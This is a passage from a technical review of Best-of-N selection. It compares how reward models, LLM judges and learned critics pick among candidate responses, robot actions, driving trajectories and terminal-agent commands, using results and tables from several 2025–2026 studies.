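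Another way to break ties is to score each response five times and average the scores. In a 500-prompt trial, this cut the share of prompts with a tied top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. For most of the broken ties, averaging apparently picked the right candidate about as often as a random choice would have.

Landesberg estimates that, with four candidates, capturing half of the available gain requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and capturing three quarters requires 0.76. These estimates are close to the normal model, in which the captured share equals the correlation. But even the within-prompt correlation is only a rough guide. In another test, which used GPT-5.2's scores as the gold score, GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but captured only 2% of the gain.

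### Picking the sound trace from flawed copies

Judges of research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report, score much longer candidates. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records of agents' work and edited one step or passage to introduce a specific flaw, such as misreading a search result. People checked that the flaw was present in the edited version and absent from the original. A judge succeeds if it gives the original a strictly higher score.

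The best judges did this for 45.7% of the flaws in reasoning, 54.5% of those in tool use and 47.5% of those in final reports. Accuracy fell further when a judge had to pick the original from a set with four to seven flawed versions. The drop was largest for records of the agent's steps and smaller for final reports, which are shorter and easier to compare.

As with RMB, part of this drop is automatic, because the original has to outscore more alternatives. The task also differs from ordinary Best-of-N selection, because the candidates are near-copies that differ in one place, whereas separate runs of an agent would differ throughout. Near-copies are harder to tell apart, but picking the wrong one may matter less.

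Scoring individual steps or passages instead of the whole record raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning flaws from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Qwen3-32B's from 0% to 21.4%.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

A language-model judge's decisions also depend on its prompt. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and several judges accepted or rejected each of the 1,920 programs. The study measures how often a judge accepts its own pick, minus how often that pick passes hidden tests. This gap is positive when the judge accepts too much and negative when it rejects too much.

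For Llama-3.1-8B at N = 16, the gap was −10.6 points with a strict prompt and +72.2 points with a more lenient one. For Ministral-3-8B, the gap moved from −9.4 to +15.5. The programs and their test results were the same each time, so the prompt's wording alone caused the changes.

The gap measures overconfidence, and an overconfident judge can still rank well, but here selection would suffer too. In a related test with the same two styles of prompt, Llama accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones under the strict prompt, and 97% of correct and 92% of wrong ones under the lenient prompt. If 30% of programs are correct and the system picks at random when the judge rejects everything, the accept-or-reject formula gives a success rate at N = 16 of about 56% with the strict prompt and 31% with the lenient one, which is barely better than using no judge. The gaps implied by these figures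 are −17 and +69 points, reasonably close to the measured ones.

So the strict judge is a much better selector, even though it rejects nine in ten correct programs, because with 16 candidates it often accepts at least one. These figures are rough, since real problems vary in difficulty and a judge that made no false acceptances in a small sample may make some in a larger one. But a benchmark that tested Llama with only one of the prompts would give a misleading measure of its ability as a judge.

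### Design choices that change the score

The same reward model can look strong on one benchmark and weak on another because their candidate pools are so different.

| Benchmark | Candidates per choice | Who wrote them | Source of the gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, by Frick and colleagues | Up to 32 | One model per pool | Automatic checks |
| RMB, by Zhou and colleagues | 3 or more | Drawn from 14 models | GPT-4's ratings |
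| RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues | 4 in most domains | Drawn from 20 models, with some human answers | Depends on the domain |
| REFLECT, by Wang and colleagues | 5 to 8 | One agent, plus edited copies | The planted flaw |

When candidates come from several models, a judge can do well by recognizing the style of the strongest model, but this doesn't help it choose among responses from a single policy. Zhou and colleagues avoided mixing responses from large models in their selection experiment because the reward models tended to favor one particular model.

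In Landesberg's results, the captured share varied widely between pools. Under one scoring protocol with four candidates, it was 86.7% on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2 but 31.8% on PPE's mathematics problems. In a trial where all four candidates came from one model, a GPT-4.1-mini judge captured 2.2%, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. That trial had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable, but its setup is the closest to how most systems would use Best-of-N.

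Filtering changes which prompts count and how many correct answers each pool contains. Most of RewardBench 2 fixes the share of correct answers at one in four. A real policy might get 90% of its answers right on one prompt and 2% on another, and the same judge would have very different success rates on the two. PPE's filter also affects the comparison between overall and within-prompt correlation. Only 30% of the variance in gold scores on its mathematics problems is between prompts, against 81% in Landesberg's main dataset, probably in part because the filter removes the easiest and hardest prompts. The overall and within-prompt correlations are therefore closer on these problems (0.38 and 0.30) than in Landesberg's dataset (0.47 and 0.27).

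A reward model can also score poorly because it lacks information that the labels depend on. In the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, the better response is the one that meets a particular user's stated needs, but in the main test the reward models don't see that user's profile. The best score in any category was 75.94%. Some of the shortfall must come from the missing profile rather than from poor judgement. Supplying the raw profile made standard reward models worse, because they hadn't been trained on such input.

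How a benchmark treats ties can affect a judge's score more than the judge's quality does. Suppose a judge gives all four candidates in every best-of-4 item the same score. It gets 0% if ties count as failures and 25% if the benchmark breaks them at random. If the software returns the first of the top-scoring candidates, the judge gets 100% on a file that always lists the correct answer first. *Time to REFLECT* counts ties as failures, which almost certainly explains how Qwen3-32B could score 0% on 140 pairs. Breaking ties at random would have put it near 50%, the same as guessing. Zhou's coding study averages over all tied candidates, which is the right way to predict how a system that breaks ties at random would perform.

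Benchmarks with few candidates understate how much judges differ. The three judges with equal pairwise accuracy are 11 points apart on a best-of-4 item with one correct answer, but 22 points apart with eight samples from a policy that is right 30% of the time. PPE goes up to N = 32, partly because Frick and colleagues expected that to move the output about as far from the original policy as reinforcement learning does. But by the standard formula, N = 32 gives a KL divergence of about 2.5, far below the 10 or so that OpenAI reported for reinforcement learning. A reward model whose curve is still rising at N = 32 could therefore fail under stronger optimization.

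## Critics that choose single actions for robots and software agents

A robot or software agent takes many actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Best-of-N can choose each action in turn, using N new candidates for the situation the previous action led to.

The critic has to rank actions within one state, which takes the place of the prompt. As with prompts, a critic can predict success well across states and still choose poorly among the actions within a single state.

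Each action a critic picks also affects which states come later. Two critics that choose different first actions may then face different states with different candidates, so an experimenter can freeze the candidates for one step but not for a whole episode. The success rate over whole episodes depends both on how well the critic ranks actions and on which states its picks lead to. Small differences in accuracy per decision also compound over an episode. A policy that gets each of 20 essential decisions right 97% of the time finishes 54% of its tasks, and at 98.5% it finishes 74%.

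The gold score is also harder to obtain. The value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. Except in very simple problems, an experimenter has to estimate it, either with a separately trained reference critic or by taking the action and observing the rewards that follow.

### Ranking goals and ranking actions

A critic can be trained to compare goals for a given action, even though Best-of-N uses it to compare actions. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) studies contrastive critics, which learn from recordings of a robot's movements. Given a recorded state and action, the critic learns to give a higher score to a goal the robot later reached than to an unrelated goal. It converts the state and action into one vector and the goal into another, and the score is their dot product.

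Best-of-N compares actions for a fixed goal. Walking straight to a door and taking a detour to it both make the door a much more likely destination than a random room. A critic could correctly rank the door above the room for both actions and still score the detour above the direct route. Singh therefore distinguishes three orderings.

| Ordering | What stays fixed | What the critic's scores should rank |
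|---|---|---|
| Goal retrieval | State and action | Goals, by whether the robot reached them |
| Graded progress | Nothing | Recorded examples, by how near the goal was |
| Fixed-query action ordering | State and goal | Actions, by value |

With perfect training, the first ordering would guarantee the third. The ideal contrastive score is

log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)] + constant

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of visiting goal g after the action, with later visits counting less, and p(g) is how common the goal is overall. For a fixed state and goal, p(g) and the constant are the same for every action, so the score ranks actions by their value under the behavior in the recordings. A real critic trained on limited data may not reach this ideal. The guarantee also doesn't cover a common variant, the cosine critic, which divides the score by the lengths of the two lists and so generally can't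 represent this ratio.

Singh first tested this on a problem with an exact gold score. A point on a plane moves by the chosen action, and the action's value is minus the remaining distance to the goal. The training data contained only moves of length 0.4 or less. The best move was always well within that range, but 71% of the candidates were outside it. The table gives the results with 256 candidates. The captured shares are calculated from the regrets.

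| Critic | Regret | Captured share | Picks longer than any training move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict value | 0.078 | 86% | 1% |
| Cosine contrastive | 0.644 | −13% | 60% |
| Cosine contrastive with some value training | 0.856 | −50% | 78% |
| Raw contrastive | 0.978 | −72% | 94% |
| Random pick | 0.570 | 0% | 71% |

The raw contrastive critic did much worse than random choice, and adding candidates made it worse. As the pool grew, the critic's score for its pick rose while the exact value fell, as happens with overoptimized reward models for text. Singh explains that a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad move that the critic overrates. If 1% of the policy's proposals are bad moves that the critic scores above everything else, a pool of 4 contains one only 4% of the time, but a pool of 256 contains one 92% of the time. The cosine critic's regret varied so much between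 training runs that its average isn't clearly different from random.

This is a harsh test, because most of the candidates were unlike anything in the training data. A policy trained on the same recordings would rarely propose such candidates.

### The same comparison in simulated mazes

Singh then used OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Across eight tasks, the raw and cosine critics had retrieval scores of 0.96 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the scores they assigned tracked progress poorly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the raw critic's rank correlation with progress was 0.22 to 0.27 in three mazes, and the cosine critic's was close to zero. The value-trained critic's correlation was 0.60 to 0.79.

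In PointMaze, the simplest maze, the value-trained critic had the lowest retrieval score of the four, 0.889. When the unrelated goals came from situations close to the current one, its score fell to 0.514, barely better than guessing. Yet it was by far the best at ranking actions, so a developer who chose a critic by its retrieval score would have rejected it.

To test action ordering directly, Singh used 1,500 queries per maze, each a combination of state and goal. A policy proposed 64 actions for each query, and every critic scored the same candidates. These tasks have no exact values, so the gold score was the average estimate of three separately trained value networks. Before looking at any critic's scores, Singh checked whether these estimates were reliable enough. A query counted only if the estimated values of its candidates usually differed by more than twice the networks' typical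 error. A maze counted only if the networks ranked actions similarly and at least half of its queries passed, either overall or at some distance from the goal.

Only PointMaze passed. For its most distant goals, 56% of queries met the standard, and the three networks' rankings had an average correlation of 0.88. With a simulated four-legged robot, the best group of queries reached 27% and the correlation was 0.55. With a humanoid, the best group reached 5% and the correlation was 0.42. For these more complex robots, the reference was too unreliable to show which critic ranked actions best.

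On the 688 reliable PointMaze queries, the average rank correlation with the reference was 0.90 for the value-trained critic, 0.41 for the raw critic and 0.23 for the cosine critic. Their captured shares were 96%, 34% and −15%. The raw critic thus beat random choice here, probably because the candidates resembled its training data. The 96% may be somewhat too high, because the value-trained critic learned by the same method as the reference networks and may share their mistakes. The exact-value problem doesn't have this weakness.

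The value-trained critic also had a more flexible network, so Singh trained every combination of network and training method. Switching the dot-product critic to value training raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.70. Keeping the contrastive training but using the more flexible network raised it only to 0.46. Most of the advantage therefore came from the training method.

The differences nearly disappeared when Singh carried out the actions. In each test, the simulator returned to one of 102 PointMaze states, the robot took the critic's chosen action, and the same policy made every later decision. Compared with choosing a candidate at random, using the value-trained critic raised the return by 0.012, using the raw critic raised it by 0.007, and using the cosine critic left it about the same. The difference between the value-trained and raw critics was too small to distinguish from noise.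 In the two harder mazes, no critic was detectably better or worse than random.

This design is likely to produce small effects, because reaching the goal one step sooner raises the return by at most about 0.01 and a competent policy can recover from most poor first moves. A system that used the critic at every step might show a larger difference, but it could also end up in states where the critic ranks actions badly.

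### Critics trained on comparisons

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) let the critic choose an action at every step of an episode. In their Best-of-N test, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer or slide a plate. A policy trained on demonstrations already did both reliably. The researchers created N candidates by adding noise to the policy's action, so a good critic only had to find the candidates that the noise had damaged least.

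One noisy action earned an average return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. Selecting actions with a perfect critic restored the original policy's returns of 898 and 1,111. With a critic trained on 500 comparisons, the return on the plate task was already lower than that of one noisy action at N = 4. From N = 16, returns were well below that baseline on both tasks, falling to 530 on the drawer and 375 on the plate, and these losses were larger than the perfect critic's gains. A critic trained on 2,000 comparisons beat one noisy action at every N tested.

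The main experiments used a planner that simulates 256 sequences of 20 actions, scores them with a learned critic and averages them, giving more weight to those with high scores. When this weighting is sharpest, the planner acts almost like Best-of-N over whole plans. One drawer critic agreed with 88% of the comparisons held back from training, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was barely related to how well a critic ranked those proposals.

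One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of short clips without knowing their true returns. A critic trained on these human labels had a held-out accuracy of 97%, yet with the sharpest selection the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The original policy had opened it in all 10 of its runs.

The problem seems to come from leaving out the 55 pairs that the researcher had marked as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by their true returns, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result, so having fewer labels didn't cause the failure. Training on only the 245 pairs that the researcher had decided, even in their true order, gave no successes. A planner with a competent policy mostly compares similar plans, and close pairs teach the critic to tell such plans apart. People find these pairs the hardest to label, and accuracy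 on decided pairs leaves them out.

The critics also tended to rank proposals less accurately in the states that strong selection reached than in those the original policy visited. This suggests collecting labels in the states the system reaches. When half of the 500 comparisons came from the planner's own episodes, the return on the drawer task under strong selection rose from 504 to 834. Most of these results come from 10 or 20 simulated runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

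### More candidates, new objects and new cities

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic on episodes in which the robot already acts on the critic's choices, so the training data includes the states those choices lead to. The policy, π0.5, is a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into short sequences of movements. It stays frozen while the critic learns from simulated attempts to pick up household objects.

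Average success on four tasks rose with N and was highest at N = 32, but only marginally higher than at 8 or 16. Gains had nearly leveled off, although 32 was the largest N tried, so success could still rise or fall at larger values. A decision took 146 milliseconds with one candidate, 233 with eight and 511 with 32. Korniak and colleagues suggest using eight on a real robot. The critic needs only what a deployed robot would have, so these results are a test-time scaling curve as well as a measure of the critic.

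Because the policy is frozen, any change in success under Best-of-N comes from the critic's choices. The critic's ranking carried over to new objects only after sufficiently varied training. On eight unseen kinds of object, Best-of-N did worse than the policy alone when the critic was trained on one or four kinds, but better when it was trained on eight.

A driving critic showed a similar weakness in a new city. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict a rule-based driving score between 0 and 1. A policy proposed 20 trajectories for each camera frame, and the critic picked one. In Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, where the critic had been trained, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true scores, and its picks scored 0.010 higher than the policy's first choices. In Boston, the new city, the correlation fell to 0.40, and the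 critic's picks scored 0.042 lower than the policy's first choices.

A positive correlation doesn't rule out such a loss, because the policy's first choice is harder to beat than a random candidate. In Boston, the critic may still have beaten a random pick, but a car that already has a sensible first choice would drive worse using the critic. Even in the training cities, the critic found little of the available gain. In a related test there, the best of 20 proposals averaged 0.965 and the policy's own choice averaged 0.887, a difference of 0.078.

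*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a deployable reward model with an oracle on the same kind of driving score, here out of 100. The reward model has a billion parameters and takes a camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation instruction and a proposed trajectory. The oracle runs every trajectory in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy scored 90.3 without selection. Choosing among four candidates raised the score to 90.5 with the reward model and 93.0 with the oracle, so the reward model captured only about 7% of the oracle's gain.

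The simulator knows where the other vehicles are and how they will move, so some of the missing 93% may be out of reach for any judge that sees only one image. The small overall gain from the reward model's picks came from greater progress along the route. That score rose from 84.4 to 87.1, while all the scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road fell slightly.

### Choosing each turn of a language agent

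A language agent in a computer terminal writes a command, reads the output and repeats, often for dozens of turns. Selecting among finished attempts requires N copies of the environment, which a user's own machine can't provide. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead applies selection at every turn. The policy proposes N commands, a second language model picks one, and only that command runs.

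The judge sees the history and all N candidates in one prompt and returns the number of the candidate most likely to make real progress. The alternatives to this listwise selection are scoring each candidate separately or comparing candidates in pairs. For eight candidates, *Mid-Harness* (2026), another study of terminal agents, counts one call for listwise selection, eight for separate scores and 28 for comparing all pairs.

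Listwise selection takes less compute but makes measurement harder. The judge gives no scores, and its choice may depend on which other candidates are in the list. An experimenter therefore can't use subset averaging, which works for scored responses, to calculate the result for N = 4 from picks made at N = 8.

Bhandari and colleagues also state when selection improves on the policy alone. Let V^π(s) be the policy's expected reward from state s. Selection doesn't hurt if

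average of [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)] ≥ 0

where the average covers the states that the system visits with selection and the actions that the judge picks in them. The bracket is the advantage of a pick over the policy's typical action. The judge can make bad picks in some states as long as it makes up for them elsewhere. By a standard identity, the total improvement equals this average divided by one minus the discount factor, so the condition is exact.

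A frozen-pool test should use states from runs in which the critic picks the actions, since a critic that ranks well in the policy's usual states may do badly in the states its own picks lead to. Each action's value should also assume that the same policy continues afterward, because an ambitious command may be the best choice for an expert but a poor one for a weaker model that can't follow it up.

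A trained critic fits this requirement more closely than an off-the-shelf language model. Bhandari and colleagues build on work by Zainullina and colleagues (2025), who trained a critic on a policy's own attempts at software tasks and then used its value estimates to choose actions. Such a critic learns what tends to happen when that policy continues. An off-the-shelf language model needs no training data and can reason about commands it has never seen, but its judgments may not reflect what the policy can do next. Bhandari and colleagues did not run a trained critic on their own candidates, so their results don't show which kind of critic ranks them better.

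The evaluation covered two policies on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, with two judges for each policy, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The success rates with selection are averages over the two judges.

| Policy | Alone | N = 4 | N = 8 | Output tokens, compared with the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 3.6 to 6.3 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% | 5.2 to 8.7 times |

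Bhandari and colleagues summarize the gains as 5 to 10%. The averages in the table show gains of 3.4 to 7.7 percentage points. Results with N = 2 were very similar to those of the policy alone. The slight drop for K2-Horizon between N = 4 and N = 8 could easily be noise.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reported similar gains. Selecting among nine actions per step instead of taking one raised success from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench and from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, another set of agent tasks.

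The token counts would have been higher if selection hadn't shortened the attempts. The agents took about 40% fewer turns with four candidates and about 50% fewer with eight, because the judges tended to choose commands that edited files, ran tests or combined several steps over commands that only gathered information. The counts in the table include only the text that the models wrote, not the growing history that the judge has to read at every turn.

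### When the judge is the better agent

Both judges were better than the policies at the tasks themselves. Bhandari and colleagues report a Terminal-Bench success rate of about 88% for Kimi-K3 and, for DeepSeek, 82% in one place and 90% in another. A judge could have worked out its own next action and picked the candidate closest to it. The gain would then partly reflect the judge's ability to solve the task.

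An operator benefits from the gain either way, but Kimi-K3 working alone solves more tasks than either policy does with a judge's help. In six of the eight settings, the judge also wrote more tokens per attempt than the policy had written when working alone. The operator may therefore do better by giving Kimi-K3 the whole task, unless it costs much more to use as an agent than as a judge.

How attempts failed suggests that the explanation differs between the two policies. For K2-Horizon with four candidates, nearly all of the gain came from fewer attempts that ran out of context or ended in an error. The share that ended in a wrong submission fell only from 20.2% to 19.5%. A judge can recognize a repeated or malformed command without knowing the solution. For Qwen3.6 with eight candidates, wrong submissions fell from 44.9% to 34.6%, so its gain could owe much more to the judge's knowledge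 of how to do the task.

The most direct control is to use the policy's own model as the judge, which *Mid-Harness* calls self-verification. Any gain then can't come from a more capable second model. It could still come from the extra reasoning, so the comparison also needs a run in which the same model uses as many tokens to reason before writing only one command. If selection still does better, the model is better at recognizing a good command than at producing one. Bhandari and colleagues did not test a judge weaker than the policy, which would be an even stricter control.

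A second control would test whether a strong judge does more than pick the command closest to what it would have written. The experimenter would save copies of the terminal at various turns, along with the candidate commands, and estimate Q^π for each candidate by letting the policy finish the task several times after running it. The judge would first write its own next command without seeing the candidates, and the experimenter would select the candidate most similar to it. Then the judge would choose from the full list as usual. If both methods had the same captured share, there would be no evidence that the judge has ranking skill beyond its ability to act. A higher share for the usual method would be evidence that the judge can also recognize good commands it would not have written.

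Results on tasks that the judge fails alone would also help, because the judge has no complete solution to pass on for those tasks. Terminal-Bench is too small for this with a judge as strong as Kimi-K3, because only about 11 of its 89 tasks would remain.

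## Experiments that give the judge more information than the policy

Extra information may make a judge's scores agree more closely with the gold score, help the judge pick better candidates, and lead to more improvement in a policy trained with that judge. In the studies below, the information usually made scoring more accurate. Its effect on trained policies ranged from nothing to a few points, and hardly anyone has isolated its effect on candidate selection.

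### Agreement with human graders

Vibe-Eval is a set of 269 questions about images, 100 of them classed as hard. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025; not the group that built RMB) had Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash compare pairs of answers to these questions. The gold score was the average vote of five people, and an individual's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with it.

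Both Gemini models scored well below that figure when they had only the question and the two answers. The researchers then added up to three kinds of information: a reference answer, a description of the image, and guidelines for rating that question. This more than doubled the correlation and raised both models above the individual human graders. The human graders also agreed more closely with the average when they had the extra information, but they improved less.

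The reference answer helped most, adding more than 0.20 to the correlation. Image descriptions added up to 0.07 when there was no reference answer, and very little once the judge had both the reference and the guidelines. On the hard questions, the extra information tripled Gemini Pro's correlation, which makes sense if the reference gives the judge an answer it can't work out itself.

The comparison with people somewhat favors the models, because each model graded every pair eight times, in both orders, which averages out noise that remains in one person's ratings. The guidelines are a bigger concern, because a language model wrote them from people's ratings of answers to the same questions. If those ratings included the votes that determined the gold score, the guidelines gave the judge some information about the gold score. The gain from reference answers doesn't have this problem.

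Zhou and colleagues also found that guidelines raised Gemini Pro's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench from 88.1% to 94.4% and Flash's from 82.1% to 88.0%. Choosing between two responses is Best-of-N with N = 2, so this result measures selection as well as agreement. Each guideline covered a whole category of prompts and contained no answers, so a deployed judge could use it too. Gemini Pro wrote ten of the guidelines, each from 20 rated responses. The test covered the same categories as those responses, so the gain on new prompts might be smaller.

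In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) changed only the reference. They asked coding agents to convert the recordings from eight neuroscience papers into a common format, which requires many small decisions about which data to keep and what each variable means. Two people rated 1,236 of these decisions on a five-level scale, and their ratings correlated at 0.607. Separate agents based on Claude and Codex then rated the same decisions.

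When the judges had the original paper, its code and a description of the task, their ratings correlated at about 0.25 with a human evaluator's. The correlation rose to about 0.50 when they also received an expert's solution and notes explaining its choices. The table shows how often each judge accepted decisions that the first human evaluator had rated acceptable or faulty, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

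| Judge | Expert's solution supplied | Accepted, of acceptable decisions | Accepted, of faulty decisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | No | 92% | 72% | 1.3 |
| Claude | Yes | 80% | 28% | 2.8 |
| Codex | No | 78% | 44% | 1.8 |
| Codex | Yes | 69% | 14% | 5.0 |
| Second human evaluator | Yes | 95% | 40% | 2.3 |

The last column is the ratio t/f from the theory section, which sets the ceiling for an accept-or-reject judge. By that measure, the expert's solution would make both judges much better at selection. It also made them stricter, and they often rejected a decision because it differed superficially from the expert's. Strictness explains why their ratios are higher than the second person's, but it doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the average of the two success rates (accepting acceptable decisions and rejecting faulty ones) rose from 60% to 76% for Claude and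 from 67% to 77% for Codex.

The human evaluators had also used the expert's solutions, so a judge without them was compared against ratings that depended partly on a document it didn't have. Some of the rise from 0.25 to 0.50 may come from sharing the evaluators' standard rather than from recognizing more genuine errors.

The evidence from *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is thinner. The paper trained language models to answer questions by searching an encyclopedia over several turns. A frozen critic read each finished attempt and labeled every search as good or bad. On 20 attempts, removing the correct answer from the critic's input moderately reduced its agreement with human labels. Without it, the critic's labels were still more accurate than giving every search in an attempt the same label based on whether the final answer was right.

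Even without the correct answer, this critic had information that a judge of single actions would lack, because it read the later searches and their results before labeling an earlier one. A deployed agent choosing its next search can't do that, but a system that selects among finished attempts could.

### Two verifiers for the same responses

Hariri and colleagues used two verifiers to score 104,160 responses to 186 competition mathematics problems, and only one of the verifiers had the reference answers. The responses came from seven runs, each with 80 attempts per problem. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generated the responses in one run, and gpt-oss-20b generated those in the other six at low, medium or high reasoning effort.

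The verifier with access to the reference answers was CompassVerifier-3B, a small model that takes a question, a reference answer and a response, then labels the response correct, incorrect or invalid. Its score is the probability it gives to the label "correct".

The verifier without the answers was Qwen3.6. It read one problem and one response at a time and graded three things on a 20-step scale: how much understanding of the problem the response showed, whether the reasoning was valid, and whether the reasoning supported the conclusion. For each criterion, Hariri and colleagues averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, and then averaged the three results. This should produce far fewer ties than asking for a single whole number, as Landesberg did.

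The area under the ROC curve was 0.983 for the verifier with the answers and 0.871 for the one without. By the formula in the theory section, the share of the available gain that a judge captures at N = 2 is twice this area minus one. If these areas applied within each problem, the verifier with the answers would capture 97% of the gain and the one without would capture 74%.

Those shares are probably too high, because the published areas pool responses across problems and runs, so a verifier can also score well by recognizing easy problems or high-effort responses. In the high-effort run, 16% of the responses reached the length limit, and a response that stops before giving an answer is easy to reject.

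The difference of 0.112 also doesn't measure the value of the reference answer, because the verifiers are different models with different training, and one gives a label while the other grades three criteria. To isolate the effect of the reference, Hariri and colleagues would have had to give it to Qwen3.6 and change nothing else.

Only the verifier that doesn't see the answers can help a deployed system choose a response. The next table gives the accuracy of this verifier's picks from 80 responses. The last column is r from Emadi's formula, which is the share of problems where the verifier picked a correct response, counting only problems that had at least one.

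| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy of the picks | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 94.62% | 86.56% | 91% |
| gpt-oss, low effort | 72.58% | 58.06% | 80% |
| gpt-oss, medium effort | 91.94% | 75.81% | 82% |
| gpt-oss, high effort | 93.55% | 81.72% | 87% |

The verifier failed to pick an available correct answer on 8% to 16% of all problems. Its r was highest on Qwen3.6's responses, even though its area under the ROC curve was much lower there (0.744) than on gpt-oss responses (0.876). This is probably because r also depends on how many of the 80 responses are correct, and when most of them are, even a random pick is usually right.

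CompassVerifier was also the judge for the 89.17% result described earlier. It chose from a different pool, in which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 wrote 80 responses to each of 120 older problems. Other selection methods chose from the same responses without using the answers. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| What did the picking | Reference answer supplied | Accuracy | Captured share |
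|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 75.56% | 0% |
| Highest average token probability | No | 65.83% | −60% |
| Highest probability of the whole response | No | 77.50% | 12% |
| Most common answer | No | 78.33% | 17% |
| CompassVerifier | Yes | 89.17% | 84% |
| Oracle | Yes | 91.67% | 100% |

(The average in the second row is of log probabilities.) All 80 responses were correct on 52 of the 120 problems, and none were correct on 10, so the selection method mattered on only 58. CompassVerifier picked a correct response on 55 of these, compared with 42 for the most common answer and about 39 for a random choice.

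This comparison holds the candidates fixed, but it is between a trained verifier that has the reference answer and simple methods that don't assess the reasoning at all. A good verifier without the answer might fall anywhere between 17% and 84%. The results from the newer pools don't show where in that range, because the problems and policies are different. The difference between CompassVerifier's 89.17% and Qwen3.6's 86.56% therefore doesn't show that a reference answer is worth less than three points.

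### A reward model that requires a reference

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents POLAR, a reward model that can only score a response by comparing it with a reference response. It takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs a single number.

In the first stage of training, POLAR learned to tell whether two responses came from the same model. Each example contained two responses from one language model and one from another, all to the same prompt, and POLAR learned to give the matching pair a higher score. This stage needs no human labels. For the second stage, people ranked three responses to a prompt from best to worst. The best became the reference, and POLAR learned to score the middle response above the worst.

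The main test of agreement worked the same way. For 3,162 questions from RMB, the top-ranked response was the reference, and the reward model had to score the second-ranked response above the third. The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR was right on 81.0% of science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best competing model. On average, it beat WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters, by 5.8 points.

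The five rivals normally score a response without a reference. Dou and colleagues tested each one with and without the reference in the prompt and reported the better result. This is a fair way to compare finished products, because each rival was also tested with the reference, but reporting only the better score doesn't show how much the reference helped any of them. A reward model trained without references may not use one well, just as standard reward models did worse when Ma and colleagues gave them a raw user profile.

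The best evidence about the reference comes from policies that Dou and colleagues trained with different reward models. They removed POLAR's first training stage, then made another version that had no reference during training or use. The table shows InternLM3-8B-Instruct's average score on 20 benchmarks after training with each version. Its score before this training was 56.49.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
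|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Without the first stage | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Without the first stage or the reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |

In the versions without the first stage, the reference added 1.85 points for the smaller model and 1.03 for the larger. The first stage added more than that, 3.15 and 2.42 points respectively. With the larger model, the reference helped on coding and knowledge benchmarks but made almost no difference on general tasks or instruction following.

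These figures suggest that an ordinary reward model can still improve a policy without references, though by less. They don't show how POLAR would perform without references, because its first stage consists entirely of comparing pairs of responses. The main experiments never use POLAR without a reference and include no Best-of-N selection.

A deployed system would therefore need a reference for every new query. If a much better model could write that reference, the system might as well return it to the user. If the policy wrote the reference, POLAR could be deployed as a judge, but it would reward similarity to an answer that might be wrong.

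In training, by contrast, only the training prompts have references, and the policy has to generalize from them. Dou and colleagues tested whether the policy could learn as much by imitating the references directly. Imitation left InternLM3's average almost unchanged at 56.44, compared with 63.18 for training with POLAR. So the benefit depended on how training used the references, as well as on having them.

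Better agreement with human preferences didn't guarantee a better policy here either. The two sizes of POLAR predicted human preferences about equally well, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 52.71 after training with the smaller reward model and 56.33 with the larger.

### What a better-informed critic adds to training

POLAR supplies the reward, so its mistakes change what the policy learns. The critic in *CriticSearch* supplies part of the reward, since its labels for individual searches are combined with the reward for a correct final answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with three versions of this feedback and measured how often its answers exactly matched the correct ones.

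| Feedback during training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 41.8 | 40.0 | 18.7 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| Critic without the correct answer | 44.9 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.6 | 36.6 |
| Critic with the correct answer | 44.2 | 42.8 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 38.4 |

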